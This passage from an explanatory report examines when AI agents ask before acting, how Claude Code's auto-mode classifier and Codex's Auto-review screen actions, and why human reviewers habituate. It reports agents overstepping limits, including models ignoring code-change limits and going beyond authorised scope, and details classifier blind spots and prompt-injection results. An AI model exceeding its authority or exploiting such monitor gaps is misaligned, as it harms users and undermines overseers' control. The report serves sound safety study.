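Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, worked much better. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on written-out calculations that took the accuracy from the signal, worked out the error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1, the cost of escalating. At 80% accuracy and a ratio of 4, for instance, the expected cost of acting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the model should act. The trained model followed the best policy in 100% of cases in nearly every test, and its lowest score was 98.3%. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

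When the researchers removed the signal, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

The 84% score overstates the model's performance, because at most cost ratios a made-up accuracy estimate often leads to the right choice. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and a model that assumes 80% accuracy will escalate, which is right for nearly every case. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, the exact accuracy matters much more, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

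So the training taught the model to weigh costs but not to recognise its own mistakes. A refund agent trained this way would apply the 90% threshold correctly. But if it assumed 80% accuracy for every request, it would escalate all 1,000 of them, and if it assumed 95%, it would escalate none. The shop would have to supply the agent's actual accuracy, for example from an audit sample that shows how often it is right on each type of request.

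The experiment covered only single yes-or-no predictions with known, fixed costs, not multi-step tasks like those Shaikh studied.

### Asking before acting in OpenAI's browsing agents

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, its first browsing agent, which could carry out longer tasks in a web browser. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran it on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025). A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

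OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before it finalised actions such as a purchase or an email. On 607 tasks in 20 risk categories, the agent asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90%. At that rate of asking, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes the agent shows them to prevent 90% of the harm.

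Some of Operator's safeguards didn't depend on the agent's judgement of a particular action. On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The agent was also supposed to refuse some tasks entirely, including bank transactions, and did so in 94% of test cases.

Later versions changed how the agent learns when to ask. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model, it fine-tuned the model on examples of when to confirm and when to refuse (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a switch to written policies. OpenAI now trains the model to follow a confirmation policy in its instructions, which includes OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions and any further rules developers set. This lets OpenAI correct a rule without retraining the model.

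OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on a new version of the confirmation test, which is scored out of 1. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for general confirmations. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also scored 0.94 for general confirmations, so the newer models did not improve in the least clearly defined category.

These high scores measure a different skill from the one DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested. To ask before every payment, a model has to recognise a payment, but it doesn't have to detect when it has chosen the wrong recipient. In effect, it applies a fixed rule written in ordinary language.

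A model could also get a perfect score on required confirmations by asking before every action. OpenAI tracks unnecessary confirmations separately, in tests based on real ChatGPT conversations, and classifies them as deceptive behaviour.

### How newer models differ

OpenAI's recent releases have not moved steadily towards asking users more or less. In health conversations, GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2, and OpenAI lists weaker questioning when information may be missing as one of GPT-5.4's main weaknesses. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 as needing less guidance than earlier models. It compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on coding work by having each model continue from points in real internal sessions. GPT-5.5 more often acted when the user was only asking questions, and more often ignored limits on which code it could change. Nearly all of this misbehaviour was low-severity.

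OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. A company that upgrades its agent to Astra could see its escalation rate rise for this reason alone.

Astra also did better on a test of whether an agent stays within its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The agent can either stop and report the problem or act outside its permissions. OpenAI found that its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

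OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models. They suggest that newer models are better at respecting explicit limits, but they don't measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### How Claude Code's auto mode checks actions

Auto mode, which puts a second model in the user's place, launched as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and opened to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

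Most actions don't reach the second model, because fixed rules clear them first. Anthropic describes three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do actions that match a narrow permission the user has set up.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
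- Everything else goes to the second model, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides which actions may run. It has more than twenty default rules about what to block, covering irreversible deletion, sending private data to outsiders, weakening security settings and skipping reviews on shared systems. A few exceptions allow harmless actions that match a rule, and users can add their own rules, exceptions and trusted services.

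The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that a persuasive justification can't influence the decision. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When Anthropic gave the classifier only the actions, it let fewer dangerous ones through but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

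Each check starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. An action that passes the filter runs. If the filter blocks an action, the same model looks at the case again and reasons step by step before deciding. This saves time and money because only the small share of actions that the filter blocks goes through the slower stage.

The session normally continues after a blocked action. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route, and Claude Code asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no one to ask, the session ends instead.

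The classifier therefore judges only whether an action is acceptable, not whether a person is needed. A counter determines when to involve the user, which works well when an agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. But the user hears about a single serious block only if the agent chooses to ask, so escalation in that case still depends on the agent's judgement. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, nothing prompts anyone to review it.

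### What the March 2026 tests found

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. It also generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the system.

| Test | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
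| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch actions that the first stage wrongly allowed. Of every 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage blocks 850, and the second releases 810 of those (95%). The second stage also releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage blocked, which adds misses.

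Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over a million actions the second stage would prevent about 81,000 false blocks and let through about 104 more dangerous actions. That is about 780 false blocks avoided for each extra miss. A false block usually means the agent has to make one more attempt. Preventing the deletion of a scratch file wouldn't justify 780 extra attempts, but a deleted customer database could easily do more damage than all of them together.

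The 17% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only about 9 misses in 52 cases. (The 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs.) The 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the classifier may miss anywhere from one overeager action in eleven to almost one in three. A sample of 52 would contain about 5 misses on average if the true rate were 9.4%, and about 15 if it were 29.7%. Nine misses is about two standard deviations from either average.

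The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample contains no overeager actions that everyone overlooked. If the classifier is also more likely to miss those actions, its true miss rate is higher than the measured rate.

### Mistaking a vague instruction for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The instruction could be read as covering that step, but the user hadn't mentioned it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that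 approval as permission for the next.

Anthropic had already told the classifier to be strict about this. Under its instructions, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" is not an order. Anthropic tried further changes to the wording, but each made the classifier worse overall.

More reasoning can't fully solve this problem, because only the user has the missing information. If someone asks an agent to delete old branches (parallel versions of the code), they may mean only the copies on their own computer or also the ones their colleagues use, and the agent can't work out which from the message alone. In the refund shop, a manager might write "sort out the Hendersons' order", and the agent might pay a $600 refund. A checker could flag $600 as a large sum and still have no way to determine whether the manager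 meant a refund or a replacement. A clarifying question in such cases takes little time and may prevent a serious mistake.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier to leave less to interpretation. The classifier is now supposed to reject some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the user requests them. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For other actions, the classifier now gets more facts. It receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the computer.

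Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested some of these changes with synthetic attacks. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not the miss rate on real work. In its August announcement, Anthropic didn't repeat the March test on real overeager actions, so it's unclear how much the 17% from that test has improved.

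On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, partly because the mode had caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did in a study Anthropic commissioned. In an update dated 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise administrators will get an email before their organisations switch. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

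### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex's counterpart to auto mode is Auto-review, a second model that decides whether to approve requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many requests to widen the sandbox for specific safe tasks instead of teaching the reviewing model to approve them.

The reviewing model receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the agent's visible messages and tool results as well as the user's messages and the proposed action, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. Anthropic's classifier did worse with this kind of context, but that was one classifier on one company's test. More context could help a model establish what an action would affect, but it could also give the agent's own account more influence over the verdict.

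Auto-review stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one more attempt. The second model still reviews the attempt, taking the user's approval into account, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial. Approval prompts for operating an app on the user's computer always go to the user.

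Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. In tests on synthetic cases, it blocked 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the main types of prompt injection, where hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file are meant to take over the agent. The prompt-injection figure fell to 90.2% when data deletion and tampering were included. OpenAI says the reviewing model mostly let those cases through because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and its researchers often agreed.

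| | Auto mode, March 2026 | Auto-review, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.4% of real actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Missed overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

These figures don't show which product is better. Auto-review's false-alarm rate covers only requests to leave the sandbox, and false alarms make up 0.07% of all Codex's actions. The rate is also correct only if users were right to approve those requests, yet Trębacz and colleagues list reviewer fatigue among the reasons for building Auto-review. Synthetic cases may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, which would skew the miss rates. In Anthropic's tests, the miss rate was three times as high for real overeager actions as for synthetic data leaks, though the two also differed in the type of harm.

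Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, made a more direct comparison. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a second model, the success rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for Sol. Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Auto mode had almost none to stop because the Claude models already resisted nearly all of them. The difference between the two products is therefore due more to the agents than to the second models. Anthropic notes that the results could change because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before they were published.

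A second model may help less as the agent improves. The developer site Tenten, summarising OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, reports that Auto-review cut the rate of unintended behaviour by four fifths for Sol (from 22.0% to 4.3%) but only by a quarter for Astra (from 2.4% to 1.8%). These figures are second-hand, and Astra's drop could be chance if the test was small. But the pattern resembles Shaikh's finding that a larger model struggled with many of the tasks a smaller one had failed. If the agent misreads an ambiguous instruction, a second model given the same words may well misread it too.

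## How do reviewers respond to frequent requests?

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how well people judge permission requests, the job that the second model takes over. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

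Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, Anthropic reports. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Commands that were hard for the classifier to judge were apparently hard for people too. If these testers had checked everything the classifier allowed, detection would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

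People also did worse as sessions got longer. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

When reviewers catch so few errors, a review can cost more than it saves. The invented refund shop loses money on every review if its reviewers catch fewer than 25% of wrong decisions. If they catch 17%, a $4 review of a very uncertain case would prevent $2.72 of errors on average, and if they catch 5%, it would prevent 80 cents.

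An approval prompt is much cheaper than a refund review, though. Five seconds of a $30-an-hour programmer's time costs about 4 cents. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Even if the programmer catches only 5% of those, prompting pays for itself if a dangerous command does more than about $800 of damage. This estimate leaves out the effect of breaking the programmer's concentration.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

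The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and they might reasonably have assumed that a study environment contained nothing worth protecting. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual, so it isn't certain that the setting made the result look worse than it would be in real life.

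Anthropic also ran the study in support of a product decision, and its announcement doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers refused. Without that number, the comparison covers only half of the job, since a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. (In the March test on real actions, the classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.4%, but those were different commands.)

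The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say that the timing of the swap was random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. It also doesn't give the size of the late group. If the group had 100 testers, 5% would be only five people.

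None of this explains away the main result. With 1,053 testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points up or down. But the figure describes one set-up, and people have done far better in another. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused these seven about 60% of the time.

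The participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers. They read plain-language descriptions and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved an unrequested action. Some of their approvals of these actions were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

### What a 97% approval rate can hide

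In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The approval rate fits either explanation, as in the refund example, and a lower rate doesn't prove that a user reviews carefully. For example, two users might each get 1,000 prompts, one of them for a dangerous command. The first user reads everything, refuses only the dangerous command and has an approval rate of 99.9%. The second approves the dangerous command but refuses 30 harmless ones because they would take the work in the wrong direction, which gives a lower approval rate of 97%.

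The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have paid less attention, the agent may have proposed better commands, or the people still answering prompts in August may have differed from those in March. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions, so they don't accept whatever appears on the screen. But a plan is a draft, and a user may reject one just to add a detail, so the higher rate doesn't show that 39% of plans were bad or that users would notice a dangerous step in one.

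The approval rate also excludes actions that users are no longer asked about. Claude Code lets users write allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A Python program can delete files or send data over the network, so a user who only wanted to stop approving test scripts has also approved those actions. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

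Other users skip the rules and turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permissions, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and links 80 of them to automatic approval. In 31 reports, some of them also among the 80, a prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval does harm.

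### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

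These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. If each mode had produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, and the systems had flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be the 6.3% and 2.4% that Anthropic reported, even though neither mode would be safer.

Users also chose their own mode, and auto mode was still a research preview. People working on production systems may have stayed with manual approval because their work was riskier. The comparison is consistent with the tester experiment's results, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

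### Do experienced users stop supervising?

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy in Claude Code gives a more favourable account of users who stop approving each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

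Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its view, new users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder played down the change, writing of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

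Other factors could explain the difference. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The users with 750 sessions were also unusually active. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day, and they may have worked differently from the start.

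Interruptions can't fully replace approvals because they serve a different purpose. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption can stop an agent that is going off track, but an agent that deletes a database may finish before the user reacts.

A survey of 203 developers casts more doubt on the idea that one kind of supervision replaces another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of those surveyed, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

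Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy reviewed the remaining requests more carefully or used more safeguards. Greater autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and it was not reliably associated with safeguards in any of 110 comparisons.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could be chance). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This second difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

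All of this is self-reported, and the sample isn't representative. The researchers also discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished the survey implausibly fast.

The agent's questions are another form of supervision. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This is some evidence that the model can detect when a task is difficult. It doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

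### Following the same reviewers over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public GitHub records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between a reviewer's first and last tenth of reviews.

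In the same projects, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than human ones in January 2025 (30.7% against 37.8%), but about 10 percentage points more often by June. Reviewers becoming more lenient overall does not fully explain this change.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. They argue that if reviewers had only learned to trust the agents, they would have approved more code while inspecting it just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during 2025. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out improvement in the code.

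### What clinical alerts show about repetition

Hospitals and clinics have studied this problem for much longer. When a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's record, the software may display a warning or reminder. The doctor can accept the alert by acting on it, or override it and carry on. Overriding a warning is therefore equivalent to approving an agent's command.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations for high override rates, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. One is overload, where people get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less to the same alert the longer they keep getting it. The records covered three and a half years and contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended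 care and 326,000 drug alerts.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference.

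Ancker and colleagues found no support for desensitisation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. It was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. However, six reminders is a small sample, and the paper cites a randomised trial in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

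These results are compatible with the decline Anthropic saw within a session, because Ancker and colleagues looked at whether people responded less over months. A tester who has just answered 50 prompts may be tired or bored for an hour and attentive again the next day.

Repetition can also lower acceptance without any loss of attention. Clinicians overrode repeats of a reminder 88% of the time when they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A doctor with a good reason to dismiss a reminder in March often has the same reason in June. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a recent review, warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may have been a duplicate or the clinician may have known of an exception.

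The timing of requests may matter as much as their number. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Most of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study appeared at that moment. A programmer who gets a permission prompt while fixing code is in much the same position.

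More recent evidence agrees with the New York study but isn't much stronger. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. Some of the data was self-reported, and because the study compared different nurses at one point in time, it can't show that the extra alerts caused these differences.

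### Claim reviews at Cigna

Sometimes reviewers receive so many requests that they have no time to review them. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to check whether treatments matched the diagnoses on claims. Cigna's doctors reportedly used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They allegedly signed off denials in large batches without opening the patients' files.

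At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At the refund reviewer's pace of eight minutes each, they would take 40,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 100 people for two months. If the reported figures are right, the decision not to examine each case was part of the process's design rather than a result of fatigue, because even a fully alert doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

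Cigna disputes this account and called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It also rejected the accusations made in a later California lawsuit, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. It describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna said the system doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if it denies the claim.

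That reply is more about the consequences of a denial than the time spent on it. A quick check may be enough when a claim is small and the rule is clear. But the rule then determines the decision, and a doctor's signature adds little protection against errors in the rule. The 1.2-second figure also doesn't measure how many denials were wrong.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The most obvious remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic found that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have eight. But people may still not judge the remaining prompts well, since even the testers who met the dangerous command early in Anthropic's experiment approved it about five times in six.

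Yan's experiment tested this more directly with a second group. A model cleared eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten for participants to review, including all seven that went beyond the request. Although most of their prompts deserved a refusal, these participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who answered all 18 prompts. The difference could be due to chance, but the shorter list didn't produce a large improvement. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of cutting hundreds of prompts a day.

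A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up, more than either of the other groups. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the other two groups, because Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment ended and the prompts people saw depended on the rules they had written.

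Evidence from medicine gives limited support for removing requests that nobody refuses. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. The drop could come entirely from removing alerts that pharmacists always overrode, which would save them time without making them more careful. For example, if pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital retires 50 that they always overrode, they override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

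Choosing which prompts to remove is also harder for an agent product. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a type of request isn't necessarily safe just because reviewers always approve it. Before removing a prompt, a company should find out what the command can do, and it should keep any standing approval as narrow as AWS recommends.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a way to make the narrow choice easier. Its system offered to remember an approval only within stated limits, such as a particular resource. The 16 participants picked "always allow" in 46% of cases, 3.5 times as often as with an ordinary prompt that granted the whole tool. The remembered approvals then covered 42% of the agent's tool calls without another prompt. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.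 Narrow limits reduce the harm from these habits even if people keep them.

Reviewing plans replaces many small questions with one larger one, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with it. But none of these studies measured whether plan review catches more of the dangerous actions. A plan to "reorganise the database" may be sensible, but one of the commands used to carry it out may delete a table, so a product that asks people to review plans still needs a check on irreversible steps.

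Some further evidence favours asking at a few points during a task. In an experiment with 48 people (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025), confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Early checks save time because they catch mistakes before the agent builds on them. A team can't assume that safety improves as much as speed and satisfaction.

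Better information in each request may help too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what changes in a file, less often approved four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. General carefulness may explain both habits. Showing more text is unlikely to be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that participants who saw a long display of an agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had important effects. For the programmer asked to approve `python3 setup.py`, a line stating that the script will delete a folder is more useful than a full record of how the agent came to propose the command.

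## What happens to reviewers when real problems are rare?

A reviewer's workload depends on how many requests arrive, but whether the reviewer catches a problem may also depend on prevalence, the share of requests that are actually harmful or wrong. Over-escalation increases the workload and lowers prevalence. In the invented refund shop, escalating everything instead of only the two unsure groups raises the number of cases from 150 to 1,000 a day and lowers prevalence from 27% to 7%. Prevalence can be far lower for a coding agent, whose user may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears.

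Psychologists have studied the effect of prevalence for two decades, mostly by asking people to find objects in pictures.

### The low-prevalence effect

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They could look at each picture for as long as they liked, and they almost never reported a tool that wasn't there. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

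People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking experiments in which searchers looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare.

Trained staff also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the women screened had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

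The radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study, so prevalence was not the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic, because it should have been higher there, where the patients seemed real.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that 125 new screeners also did worse when 5% or fewer of the bags contained a threat than when half did.

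How often each type of threat appears also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. A programmer who often refuses network requests might therefore still miss a rare command that deletes a backup.

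That last step relies on analogy, as does any conclusion about approval prompts drawn from these experiments. Participants in the experiments searched cluttered images, whereas a prompt usually shows one command, and the hard part is working out what it would do. The experiments make it likely that reviewers in agent products also miss more problems when problems are rare, but we can't use them to estimate how many more.

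### Do reviewers see less, or demand stronger evidence?

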